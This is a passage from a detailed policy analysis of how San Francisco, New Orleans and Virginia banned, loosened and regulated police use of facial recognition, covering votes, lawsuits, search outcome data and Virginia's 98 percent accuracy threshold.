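Supervisor Catherine Stefani cast the only vote against the ordinance. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the May 14 debate was about the burdens the new oversight rules might place on the police and the transit system, not about the facial recognition ban. Stefani made a similar argument in 2024, when she supported a ballot measure to loosen the rules and said officers should be fighting crime instead of filling out paperwork.

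### Phones, prosecutors and the sheriff

The board had to revise the ban within months. It had defined facial recognition as any automated process that helps identify or verify a person by the face, which covered the face unlock on iPhones that city employees carried. In December 2019 the supervisors took up an amendment, which Biometric Update's *San Francisco officials revise ban, forget government devices have in-built facial recognition* attributes to an oversight. The city may now own devices with the feature as long as employees do not use it.

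The amendment may have unintentionally narrowed the ban. The first version barred the use of any information obtained from facial recognition. The current San Francisco Administrative Code bars information obtained from facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". A lawyer could argue that this wording doesn't cover results from another police force's software. The police department did not argue this when its searches through other forces became public.

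The ban, the first by an American city on government use of facial recognition, has also never fully covered the district attorney and sheriff. California law limits a city's power to interfere with their investigations, so both can exempt themselves by certifying that compliance would obstruct their work. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit of how the ordinance has worked, counted 26 exempt technologies at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's, and its examples for both offices include facial recognition software.

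### Proposition E

Voters made the largest change. Breed, who had complained for years that the surveillance law "hobbled law enforcement", put Proposition E on the March 5, 2024 ballot. It passed by 120,529 votes to 102,288, or 54.09 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*.

Under the 2019 law, police could not use a new technology until the board approved a policy for it. Under the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024), they can start using it at once, must submit a policy within a year, and may continue afterward unless the board passes an ordinance disapproving it. Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* reports that one of Breed's staff described this to the supervisors as a year "to experiment".

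Drones and public safety cameras are entirely exempt from the surveillance law. Police may fly drones in vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations, and the police chief can now install the cameras after a community meeting. Until January 1, 2027, the supervisors need eight of their eleven votes to amend the new chapters on police policy and cameras. After that, a simple majority is enough.

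Proposition E's effect on the facial recognition ban is disputed. The measure left the ban's text unchanged, so EFF's lawyers concluded that the ban still applied to everything the police did, including drones and cameras. The City Attorney's Office read the measure differently, and the official ballot summary said it would let police install cameras "including those with facial recognition technology". The Controller's auditors later also concluded that police may use the software on video from pursuit drones.

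The text favors the city's reading. The ban overrides conflicting provisions of its own chapter, Chapter 19B of the Administrative Code. But Proposition E also placed the exemptions for drones and cameras in other chapters, which remove that equipment from all of Chapter 19B, including the ban. The drone chapter also overrides any conflicting ordinance. Under this reading, the ban still covers a detective who wants to search a still from a shop's camera, but it no longer covers a police drone overhead. Proposition E would therefore have exempted live scanning from the air, the use closest to the tracking that advocates feared in 2019.

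Accuracy played no part in the case for the measure. Breed promised "21st-century technology tools" against retail theft and car break-ins, and Supervisor Matt Dorsey pointed to the shortage of officers. Chris Larsen, a technology billionaire and a major donor to the campaign, called cameras a "force multiplier". Mission Local reported that most attention had gone to the measure's provisions on car chases and the powers of the Police Commission, which oversees the department. The result is therefore poor evidence of what voters thought about facial recognition, although the summary mentioned it.

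Police have since acquired much more equipment. They began buying drones soon after the vote, and EFF (2024) accuses them of knowingly breaking a state law that requires elected officials to approve such purchases first. They used the one-year pilot period for GPS trackers, according to an ordinance of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2026). Larsen helped pay for a $10 million Real Time Information Center that coordinates drones and plate readers. It can also take live feeds from networks of about 15,000 cameras that the city does not own, according to EFF's *San Francisco Gets An Invasive Billionaire-Bought Surveillance HQ* (2025). In September 2026 the city kept its plate readers but tightened the rules for them, KQED's *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions* (2026) reported. In October the Police Commission approved new drone rules that critics say protect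 privacy too little, according to Kafton's *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say* (2026).

These purchases make the ban matter more. In 2019 it kept police from using facial recognition software on a limited supply of footage. Repealing it now would let them run the software on footage from a citywide network, much of it live.

### Searches run by other police forces

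The ban did not stop searches entirely. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco police had made at least five requests since 2019, none of which returned a match, according to a summary of the Post's article by SFist, a local news site. Austin police had made substantially more requests.

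The San Francisco figure came from the police department's report to the Board of Supervisors. The ordinance allows a department to receive information by accident, but only if nobody there asked for it, and these officers had asked. Police spokesman Evan Sernoffsky acknowledged that the searches violated the ban and said the officers had acted without authorization. He would not say whether the department had disciplined them.

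The count of five is a minimum. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney whom voters had removed from office, alleged that officers circulated "be on the lookout" notices with suspects' photographs, expecting another force to run a search unasked. Sernoffsky called that an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Such notices would leave little trace in the department's records, so the count doesn't show who is right. If the count is roughly complete, though, the ban greatly reduced police use of the technology. Miami police, by comparison, ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024.

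### The lawsuit and the price of enforcing the ban

Secure Justice, a nonprofit whose director, Brian Hofer, helped write the ordinance, says the five searches were not the only ones. 48 Hills (2025) reported that in 2021 the group obtained documents that it says show police sending searches to the Daly City police and to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, where local and federal agencies share information. Secure Justice gave the city formal notice of violations in June 2023 and sued in July 2024.

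The suit alleges that the department left several borrowed searches out of its annual reports. It seeks a court order against further use and an audit of the previous five years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans*. It also covers matters unrelated to facial recognition, such as a device that counts park visitors.

KALW reports that the suit cites a 35 percent error rate in identifying darker-skinned women. That closely matches the *Gender Shades* figure, which is an error rate for classifying gender, not for identifying people. If that is the source, the mistake would matter little to the outcome, because the city would have broken the ordinance even if every search that other agencies ran for its police had been correct.

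The case was still going on in July 2026, when Hofer told 48 Hills for *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* that his group was "presently litigating against the city for violating that ban." An earlier attempt to enforce the ordinance failed. EFF and the ACLU sued in 2020 over police use of a business district's cameras during the George Floyd protests, but a court threw the case out and they lost on appeal.

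While the suit continued, Dorsey introduced a bill on September 30, 2025, with board president Rafael Mandelman and Supervisor Stephen Sherrill, to stop courts from making the city pay the legal costs of people who successfully sue it under the ordinance. Dorsey argued that these payments encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" and let the advocates who wrote the law profit from it, according to The Voice of San Francisco. EFF replied that residents usually cannot enforce the law without a lawyer and that police could avoid the costs by obeying it.

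The city gets 30 days to correct a violation before anyone can sue. A resident who wins can get a court order or a declaration that the city broke the law, but no damages. Without attorney's fees, few lawyers would take such a case, and hardly anyone could enforce the ban.

Oversight has weakened in other ways too. In December 2024 the board unanimously passed Peskin's amendments to the surveillance law, which required departments to report every two years instead of every year (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments*, 2024). The amendments also required the reports to include any complaints about the receipt of facial recognition results. In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page ordinance that cut the city's audit of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Staff had used AI to look for redundant requirements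 in the city's code. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties (Mission Local, 2026). In the fall Dorsey called the surveillance law "labyrinthine" and asked 41 departments what complying with it cost them (48 Hills, *Dorsey pushes an end to Housing First*).

### Whether accuracy mattered

In the recorded debates over these changes, no San Francisco official cited improved accuracy as a reason to lift the ban, and none of the measures proposed repealing it. The officials who wanted looser rules talked about crime, staffing, paperwork and legal fees. In 2019, Engardio had wanted the city to reconsider the ban when the technology improved. By December 2024 he was a supervisor, and he voted for Peskin's amendments, which left the ban in place. The best algorithms were by then finding more than 99 percent of people in tests on mugshots, so his condition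 had arguably been met, at least for clear photographs. The law did not require anyone to check whether the technology had improved.

This record counts against the accuracy hypothesis, though less heavily than the ban's seven-year survival might suggest. The ban is an ordinary ordinance that a majority of the supervisors could repeal, and a majority has been willing to loosen other parts of the surveillance law. Its survival might mean that most of them still object to the technology itself, but they have never had to vote on that question alone. Repeal would have meant an open fight over the best-known part of the law, while Proposition E gave police tools they wanted without that fight.

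Legitimacy alone also does not easily explain the loosening. The 2019 findings called for public debate and enforceable safeguards for every surveillance technology, but voters and supervisors later cut back those protections. Support for them weakened as concern about crime grew, without any new evidence that the tools worked better or threatened privacy less. In a 2025 audit, the Controller warned that exempting police drones and cameras increased the risk of profiling and improper monitoring. Nine months later, the supervisors voted to make such audits less frequent.

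## New Orleans: banned in 2020, allowed in 2022, contested since 2025

Unlike San Francisco's supervisors, the New Orleans City Council voted directly on its facial recognition ban. In July 2022, nineteen months after the ban passed, the council lifted most of it. In the reported debate, supporters of the repeal offered no test results for the software. A year later, the first data on police searches showed poor results, but the council continued to allow the searches.

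### A ban that followed years of denials

For years New Orleans officials said that their police did not use facial recognition. In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that detectives did use it, by sending images to the Louisiana State Police and the FBI, which had the software. When asked about facial recognition, officials had pointed to a rule against it at the city's camera hub, the Real Time Crime Center. But The Lens later explained that officers could take stills from the hub's footage and ask the state to search with them. In early November 2020, the city was still telling the ACLU of Louisiana, in response to a records request, that "The Police Department does not employ facial recognition software."

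The council passed the ban in December by 6 votes to 1, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. Police superintendent Shaun Ferguson told members that he had "no idea we even had access to this" and that his department had no policy on it but wanted time to write one. He also compared the software to publishing a suspect's photograph, saying that people who call in with a name are sometimes wrong too.

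Two of the council members who refused to wait, Jason Williams and Helena Moreno, said the city should ban the technology until it had a comprehensive policy or until the software became more reliable and less biased. Williams, who had sponsored the ban, therefore accepted that better accuracy could be a reason to end it. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance, the local group that had helped draft the ordinance, disagreed. He said that waiting for a fix was "just missing the point", because the software's bias came from deeper inequities, and that the real story was that police had been lying.

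The timing suggests that secrecy mattered more than error. Privacy advocates had argued for years that the software falsely matched Black people more often, without winning a ban. The concealment came to light in late 2020. Verite News, another local outlet, reported that this discovery and the superintendent's apparent ignorance persuaded some council members that police should not have the technology.

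The ordinance barred city officials from obtaining or using facial recognition or any information derived from it. It also banned predictive policing software, software that tracks people by traits such as clothing or size, and cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to intercept data from phones. It exempted facial recognition evidence that no city official had requested or known about. An earlier draft would also have required council approval for new surveillance tools and annual reports on their use, but Williams removed those provisions at the request of the police. That left little beyond the bans, whereas San Francisco's law also included oversight of all other surveillance tools.

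### The 2022 reversal

The ban passed when murders were at their lowest in decades. Myers reported in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* that the city had 145 murders in the first half of 2022, far more per person than any other US city. The police force had meanwhile shrunk to its smallest size in decades.

Mayor LaToya Cantrell's administration wrote a repeal ordinance, and council member Eugene Green introduced it in February. The draft made the technology available to "the City or any City official" and allowed searches in any criminal investigation, not only those into violent crime, provided that another agency ran them. Opponents had reason to worry about that wording, because civilian departments had recently used the city's cameras to dispute a workers' compensation claim and to justify firing employees. In June, Moreno, JP Morrell and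 Lesli Harris objected to the draft in committee. Joseph Giarrusso, a fourth member, also saw "red flags" in the authority it granted.

Green withdrew the draft and came back in July with a narrower one. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the new version listed 39 crimes that police could investigate with facial recognition. The bans on predictive policing and on tracking people by their traits remained, while cell-site simulators became legal. Police still could not run the software themselves and had to ask the Louisiana State Analytical and Fusion Exchange, a center where state, local and federal agencies share information.

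Sergeant David Barnes described the procedure to the council. An investigator first had to exhaust every other way of identifying the suspect. A supervisor then checked that the investigator had reasonable suspicion and sent the image to the fusion center. Staff there searched a database of mugshots and other identified faces, and several had to agree separately before they reported a match. WGNO reported that an amendment by Giarrusso limited the tool to trained police officers and barred arrests based on a match alone.

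Supporters mostly argued from crime and staffing. Cantrell called facial recognition a "force multiplying tool" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022). The NOLA Coalition, a partnership of more than a hundred businesses and community groups, made repeal one of its first demands. Williams, who had since become district attorney, told the council that the technology he had helped to ban "could be an amazing tool". Police had arguably met one of the two conditions he and Moreno set in 2020, since they had written a detailed policy and the federal court's monitors had no objection to it. In the reported arguments, nobody claimed that the software had met the other condition by becoming more reliable or less biased.

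The demand for evidence came from opponents. When Harris questioned him, Barnes said he did not know how often police had used the technology before the ban or what had come of it. "You have no data, sitting here today, telling me that this actually works," she replied. In May, a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had told the council that such tools had no demonstrated impact on crime (EPIC, 2022). After the vote, the ACLU of Louisiana said that police and the ordinance's sponsors had both admitted having no evidence that it would reduce violence.

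Morrell and Harris also raised an objection that better accuracy would not resolve. They warned that state legislators could change the definition of a listed crime, and that police might then use the software against people seeking abortions. Morrell gave the example of a law that counted fetuses as murder victims.

Accuracy came up only as a matter of procedure. Green said the police policy contained adequate safeguards, including steps to ensure accuracy, and Barnes said the layers of human review would prevent misidentification. In one respect this was a better argument than citing a laboratory score, because it concerned the whole process from image to arrest, but it was a prediction about a procedure with no track record. Favorable test results were available by then, and the Security Industry Association had been promoting them since 2019. Yet even its *As Cities Face Violent Crime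 Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) attributed the New Orleans vote to the murder rate.

The council passed the amended ordinance by 4 to 2 on July 21. Most reports give that count, but The Lens later gave it as 5 to 2. New Orleans City Council's *Completed Agenda* (2022), the official record, shows that the ordinance passed but gives no tally. It lists Moreno, one of the council's seven members, as absent when the council voted on routine business that day, and The Lens also reported that she missed the facial recognition vote. With at most six members voting, the count could not have been 5 to 2. Myers names the four members in favor (Green, Giarrusso, Freddie King and Oliver Thomas) and the two against (Morrell and Harris).

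Morrell and Harris proposed requiring police to get a judge's approval for each search, but their amendment failed on a tie. Moreno was at home with COVID-19. Her vote probably would have passed the amendment, though it could not have stopped the repeal.

### Safeguards without a judge

Two weeks later, on August 4, Moreno, Morrell and Harris tried again with a separate ordinance. The original version would have required officers to get approval from a judge or magistrate commissioner before requesting a search, and to swear that they had followed the department's policy and exhausted other means of identification.

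The judges of the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court objected. On the evening before the vote, their administrator, Rob Kazik, wrote to council members that the judges had received no presentation on how the technology worked or how police would use it. He said they would need time to gain a "thorough understanding" of it before they could consider a role. The sponsors dropped the requirement, and the council passed the rest 6–0, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*. A resident, Jenny Fischman, asked why the council had allowed the technology at all if the judges didn't understand it.

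The council replaced the judges' approval with a working group. Searches therefore began with no outside check on individual requests, only the supervisors and analysts Barnes had described. The ordinance prohibited using the software to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. It also required quarterly reports on how often searches produced matches and on the demographics of the suspects, and a "detailed review" of effectiveness after a year, according to Governing's *New Orleans City Council Regulates Facial Recognition*. Because of those reports, New Orleans is one of the few American cities where the public can see what police searches achieved.

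### Thirteen searches, no arrests

AH Datalytics, a consulting firm that works for the council, analyzed the requests that police made between October 1, 2022, and July 1, 2023. Verite News published the results, which account for all 15 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Canceled because police identified the suspect another way | 1 |
| Denied because the case, an identity fraud, was not eligible | 1 |
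| Searched, no match | 8 |
| Searched, "bad match" | 2 |
| Searched and matched, but police arrested a different man | 1 |
| Searched and matched, case still open | 2 |

Police had not arrested anyone the software had matched. They arrested someone else in one case, a homicide, and noted that the man the software had matched had not been in the area at the time.

The eight searches without a match are not necessarily errors, because the suspect may not have been in the database. The five matches are more troubling, because two were wrong, a third very probably was, and nobody had confirmed the other two. Several analysts were supposed to agree on each match before reporting it, and Barnes had told the council that this review would prevent misidentification, but it did not prevent the wrong matches among these five. Detectives did not arrest any of the people whom the software had wrongly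 matched, so the later checks worked.

Thirteen searches are too few to show that the tool was useless. Police in Miami made about seven arrests for every 100 searches. If searches in New Orleans had led to arrests at the same rate, there would still have been more than a one-in-three chance of no arrests from 13 searches. The low number of searches is a stronger argument against the repeal than their results. Supporters had presented facial recognition as a response to 145 murders in six months, but police then used it fewer than twice a month. Even if every search had found the right person, the effect on violent crime would have been small.

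All 15 requests concerned Black people, 14 of them men. New Orleans is a majority-Black city, and the figures don't include the race of all suspects in eligible crimes, so they can't show whether officers used the software more readily on Black suspects. But because false matches occur mostly between people of the same demographic group, almost anyone these searches wrongly matched would have been Black.

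In 2022 the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office used facial recognition to identify a suspect in a robbery of luxury purses in Metairie, a suburb of New Orleans. The software wrongly matched the suspect to Randal Reid, a man in Georgia, and later checks failed to catch the error. The office obtained a warrant, and Reid spent about a week in jail for a crime he had nothing to do with. New Orleans ordinances do not bind the parish sheriff, so neither the 2020 ban nor the 2022 safeguards could have protected him.

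### Why poor results did not bring the ban back

Opponents of the repeal took the figures as proof that they had been right. Andrew Tuozzolo, Moreno's chief of staff, wrote that those who had called lifting the ban "key" to solving violent crime "were wrong". Eye on Surveillance said the report confirmed what it had argued for years. But the council did not restore the ban.

Part of the explanation is that Moreno, Morrell and Harris made up only three of the seven members, so a new ban needed a fourth vote from someone who had supported the repeal. The safeguards ordinance gave the repeal's supporters no reason to reconsider, because it required police to publish their success rate but none of its reported terms made continued use depend on good results.

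The supporters' case also did not depend on a success rate, because they had argued that a shrinking force needed every available tool. The police department did not directly answer Verite's questions about effectiveness, and its spokesperson called facial recognition "one of the many tools available to investigators". Low use also made the technology look less threatening. Thirteen searches in nine months, each with a supervisor's approval, did not resemble the mass surveillance that the 2020 campaigners had warned about.

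New Orleans tests the accuracy hypothesis twice, because the council lifted its ban without evidence that the tool worked and kept the tool after the first evidence was bad. The council may have been right to discount nine months of data, but no member who had supported the repeal is on record asking for better data before deciding.

The figures also left out much of what police were doing because they covered only requests to the state fusion center. By 2023, officers were also receiving matches from a private network that made no such requests and filed no reports with the council.

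### Project NOLA

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It places cameras on homes, businesses and churches whose owners agree to host them, and monitors the footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the network has about 5,000 cameras, around 200 of which can run facial recognition. Most of those 200 are in the French Quarter, the Warehouse District and the Central Business District.

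The system uses live facial recognition. When authorities announce that they want someone for a felony, Lagarde or another supervisor adds the person to a watchlist. Lagarde also adds people at the request of state and federal agencies. When the software finds a likely match, an app sends the match and its location to officers' phones. Lagarde says he began in 2022, but French (2025), in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, dates the first face-scanning cameras to 2023.

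Lagarde describes the software as a proprietary "mashup of multiple algorithms". A federal test score for any one of those algorithms would not show how well they work together on a Bourbon Street crowd. To judge the alerts, the council would have needed to know how many faces the cameras scanned, how many alerts officers received and how many were correct. Biometric Update reported criticism that police had no system for logging or disclosing evidence from facial recognition. Without such a log, police could not calculate an error rate for the alerts.

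In May 2025 Douglas MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer of the Washington Post revealed that city police had relied on the network for at least two years. The ACLU called it the first known case of an American police department using live facial recognition at scale. The council had never approved this use. The 2022 ordinance let officers request a search of a suspect's image while investigating a listed crime, and Agaro (2025) concluded in *Project Dystopia* that the live alerts violated the ordinance.

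Williams defended the arrangement by comparing an alert from Lagarde to a call from a neighbor who sees a crime while "looking out of her window". The comparison fits Lagarde's ordinary cameras better than the 200 that scan faces. A neighbor reports what she happens to see, but the software checks everyone who walks past against a list that police help to supply. The 2020 ban let police use results that nobody in the city had requested or known about, but that exception would not have covered a steady stream of alerts to an app on officers' phones.

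Anne Kirkpatrick, Ferguson's successor as superintendent, paused the alerts in April 2025 after the Post began asking whether they were legal. The pause first applied to the 8th District, which includes the French Quarter, and extended to the whole city a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Police continued to use the network. On May 16 ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Kirkpatrick said police had used facial recognition that day to identify one of them. She called the escape "the exact reason why facial recognition technology is so critical".

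### The ordinance that failed in 2025

Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the rules. In June 2025 Green and Thomas proposed Ordinance 35,137, which would have legalized live facial recognition. Police could have used it to find missing people and to investigate 49 crimes, ten more than in 2022, including purse snatching and drug possession with intent to distribute. The city could have contracted with Project NOLA or built its own system. Kirkpatrick wanted a city system. Lagarde did not want police to have direct access to his system, saying he wanted to protect people's privacy.

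The ACLU of Louisiana warned that New Orleans would have become the first US city to authorize live facial recognition by law if the ordinance had passed. Green, a supporter, cited two recent cases in which the cameras had identified a suspect and asked critics to "point to me the instances where the technology has been abused". He did not say what share of alerts were correct, and the system left so few public records that critics could hardly document abuse.

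The opponents argued mainly about government power. The campaign group MediaJustice objected in *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025) that the council would be rewarding police for breaking the rules instead of holding them accountable. The ACLU of Louisiana feared pervasive tracking of people's movements and associations and warned that state or federal agencies could take over the system.

That last fear became the center of the debate because of Act 399, a state law that took effect on August 1. The law made it a felony for local officials to intentionally refuse a request for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. The ordinance prohibited police from using the data for immigration enforcement, but an officer who obeyed that rule might commit a crime under state law. "If you don't cooperate with ICE, you go to jail," Morrell said, explaining why he would vote no. A federal court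 agreement that kept city police out of most immigration work took precedence over state law, but the city was asking a court to end the agreement.

Green said he trusted the police and the city's oversight. The sponsors postponed the vote several times, and in August Thomas withdrew the ordinance. In September, a spokesperson for his mayoral campaign told Axios that the proposal needed "further study on impacts" and that the legal effect of the new immigration law also needed study.

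The first reason is vague enough to include accuracy, but nothing in the reported debate suggests that test results or error rates decided the matter. The second is a legitimacy objection, which better software would only have strengthened. The same two sponsors had also sponsored the repeal in 2022, when murder was the main public worry. In 2025 they could cite the New Year's Day terrorist attack and the jail escape, but they still did not bring their ordinance to a vote.

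### The position in 2026

The withdrawal left the 2022 ordinance in force and the cameras on. In August 2025 Lagarde said that the Louisiana State Police and several federal agencies still received his alerts. The recipients included Troop NOLA, a state police force that patrols New Orleans. City police continued to receive crime footage from the network, as they had for 15 years. The cameras therefore still scanned people walking through the French Quarter as before, although the city's own officers officially no longer received the alerts.

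It is doubtful that even that limit held, because Stanley reported in April 2026 that city police were still using live facial recognition. If the report is right, the pause, like the denials before 2020, changed what the department said in public more than what its officers did.

Helena Moreno, who opposed the 2022 repeal and wrote part of the safeguards, is now mayor. Her administration's clearest decision on police surveillance has been not to apply to the Trump administration's Model Cities Initiative, which offers $300 million in grants for high-tech policing to local governments that cooperate with mass deportation. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* that the city, which has a serious budget crisis, considered applying but announced on August 31 that it would not. Edith Romero of Eye on Surveillance credited residents'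 opposition and said the grant would have meant sharing immigration information with federal agencies.

In the same month, the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drone flights, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The department plans to use drones more widely. The council had required the same kind of reports on facial recognition in August 2022, but those covered the requests that police made to the state, not the alerts that Project NOLA sent to officers' phones.

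## Virginia: a ban replaced by an accuracy threshold

Unlike the New Orleans council, Virginia's legislature required test results when it lifted its ban. In 2021 it barred local and campus police from using facial recognition, and in 2022 it let them use software that had found the right person at least 98 percent of the time in a federal test. Fifteen algorithms met that standard. But the 2022 law expired on July 1, 2026, and the ban came back.

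### The 2021 ban

In November 2019, gang detectives in Norfolk signed up to try Clearview AI's app without the mayor or most of the city council knowing. The police chief, Larry Boone, said in Government Technology's *Virginia Lawmakers Vote to Restrict Police Biometric Tech* that they used it in about 20 investigations over three months and that it helped them make nine arrests. Boone, who said "our current society isn't quite ready for that," ended the trial anyway because he thought the public needed to discuss the tool first.

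The Virginian-Pilot newspaper exposed the trial and then found others. The Associated Press (2021) reported that Virginia Beach police had twice denied using Clearview, but that records showed ten of their detectives had accounts. The State Police and the Hampton and Newport News departments also denied using the technology before admitting it, according to Burke Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto*.

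Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic delegate, responded with a bill that would have let a city council authorize the technology. Ryan McDougle, a Republican senator, wanted one policy for the whole state, so he proposed the stricter rule that only the legislature could authorize it. He also worried that poor or manipulated images would produce false matches. iNFOnews reported that no lawmaker voted against the bill. Governor Ralph Northam added an exemption for airports, which the House of Delegates accepted by 99 votes to 1, according to Government Technology.

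The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies, etc* (2021) barred local and campus police from buying or deploying the technology unless a statute expressly allowed it. Any such statute had to keep the system under the department's "exclusive control", keep its data confidential and require a warrant to access it. EPIC's *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) pointed out that the exclusive control requirement ruled out Clearview and other commercial products. According to Aird, who called the law "a de facto ban", it also ended local use of a shared Washington-area system that held about 1.4 million mugshots. The law never covered the State Police.

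Aird justified the bill by saying that citizens should know about and control police use of the technology, and that the databases had misidentified Black and brown people on a large scale. The ban therefore rested on objections about both public control and accuracy, but secrecy prompted it. Norfolk's reported results were good, with nine arrests from about 20 investigations. That is a much higher yield than Miami's seven arrests per 100 searches, although Norfolk's chief was counting investigations, not searches. None of the law's conditions for a future authorization concerned accuracy.

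Whether the ban was meant to be temporary is disputed. In 2022 several lawmakers said they had seen it as a pause while the legislature evaluated the technology, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it a "moratorium" in its *SB 741 Support Letter* (2022). The ban's text gives this reading little support. It prohibited use "unless and until" the legislature authorized it, but it set no end date and ordered no evaluation. The state's sheriffs had asked Northam to require a second vote in 2022 before the ban could take effect, but the final law contains no such clause.

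### What the 2022 law required

Senate Bill 741 replaced the ban on July 1, 2022, one year after the ban took effect. Scott Surovell, a Democratic senator from Fairfax, sponsored it, and Jay Leftwich, a Republican delegate from Chesapeake, sponsored the House version. The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) deleted the 2021 conditions on exclusive control and warrants and required a minimum score on an accuracy test.

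| Part of the law | What it required |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | NIST must have tested the software. It needed at least 98 percent true positives on one or more relevant datasets and "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to supply NIST results every year. |
| Permitted uses | Fourteen, including identifying a person reasonably suspected of a crime, a victim, a witness, a missing or dead person, or someone in custody |
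| Forbidden uses | Tracking an identified person in public in real time, or building an image database from live video |
| Status of a match | Police could not cite it in an application for a search or arrest warrant, but it could serve as evidence of innocence |
| Policy | The State Police had to publish a model policy by January 1, 2023, covering training, records and a second examiner's check. Other departments had to adopt it or write one at least as strict. |
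| Reporting | Each year, the number of searches, candidate lists, leads and closed cases, the types of crime, the demographics of the people searched for, and the algorithm used |
| Penalties | For an operator's first violation, a Class 3 misdemeanor (a fine) and retraining. For a second, dismissal and a Class 1 misdemeanor, which can mean jail. |
| Review and expiry | A state review by November 1, 2025, and a sunset clause ending the whole law on July 1, 2026 |

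The long list of permitted uses was not very restrictive. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, an article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, objected that police needed only reasonable suspicion to run a search, however minor the crime. New Orleans had at least listed the qualifying crimes. Critics also wanted a warrant requirement. Surovell answered that Fairfax County police had run more than 12,000 searches before the ban and that the courts could not handle that many warrant requests.

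The limits on live facial recognition also left a gap. The law forbade tracking "an identified individual", which describes following someone police have already named. Alerting officers that a passerby resembles a face on a watchlist, as Project NOLA did in New Orleans, is arguably not tracking.

The new law was stricter than the ban in one respect, because it also covered the State Police, who already searched a mugshot database. Leftwich asked colleagues whether they wanted the agency to use facial recognition "with guardrails or not".

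The reporting rules were the most ambitious part. A department that followed them would have shown the public how often its searches produced a lead and closed a case, which almost no American police force does. But the criminal penalties applied only to operators who broke their department's policy or ran an unauthorized search. The ACLU of Virginia and its allies warned legislators in a letter, *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), that a department could leave out or misreport data without consequences.

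### What the 98 percent rule measured

"True positives" means the hit rate. The law set no limit on false matches, so a system could meet the threshold even if it returned the wrong person in every search for someone who isn't in the database.

The state's purchasing office, the Department of General Services, had to turn the rule into a list of products. Its *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025) set out two ways to qualify. An algorithm could reach 98 percent on three datasets in NIST's search tests, where the office counted a hit whenever the right person ranked first, however low the match score. Or it could reach 98 percent on five datasets in NIST's verification tests, which compare two photographs, as a passport gate does.

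An algorithm that works well at a passport gate may not work well in a large search. Suppose it falsely matches one in a million pairs of strangers. It would almost never do so at a gate, but a search of the Washington area's 1.4 million mugshots would produce an average of 1.4 false matches, and about three-quarters of searches for people not in the database would return at least one.

The law also required only one good result, on any "relevant" dataset, although the purchasing office asked for more. Results can differ widely between datasets. Clearview's 2024 algorithm missed far more people when the older of the two photographs was taken in their early teens, so a detective searching old juvenile photographs could not rely on a 98 percent score on adult mugshots.

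The law required "minimal performance variations" without setting a numerical limit, and the purchasing office repeated the phrase without defining it. Neither specified whether it meant variations in hits or in false matches. For good photographs, the large remaining gaps are in false matches, which the 98 percent figure does not measure.

The enacted text requires 98 percent accuracy for the dataset as a whole, but many people thought the rule was stricter. The official summary of the bill described 98 percent accuracy "across all demographic groups", and Insurance Journal reported it that way. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, which trains prosecutors and police, still used that description. Under the enacted text, an algorithm that found 90 percent of a group making up a tenth of the dataset and 99 percent of everyone else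 would score 98.1 percent. Only the undefined word "minimal" could then keep it off the list.

The ACLU of Virginia made the broadest criticism, that NIST's tests do not reflect how police use the software. It argued that NIST tests what the vendor submits, uses smaller databases than police do, leaves out human reviewers, and had not measured demographic gaps on surveillance images. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) replied that NIST searches up to 12 million images of varying quality, at least as many as police would have. Twelve million is far more than a regional mugshot system holds, but Clearview's collection was more than 800 times as large. The association also acknowledged that NIST's program was not set up to certify an accuracy standard.

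The purchasing office partly agreed with the critics. It told departments that fair outcomes also depend on trained examiners and sound investigation, and that they should ask the vendor to confirm that they were running the approved version.

The office's June 2025 list includes 15 algorithms from ten developers, among them Clearview AI, Idemia, Innovatrics, Corsight AI and Gemalto Cogent. The standard was not demanding. The best algorithm in NIST's 2018 tests missed only 0.2 percent of people, while Virginia allowed 2 percent. Passing is also weak evidence that an algorithm won't contribute to wrongful arrests, since Idemia's algorithms ran the Florida system that wrongly matched Robert Dillon.

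### How the bill passed

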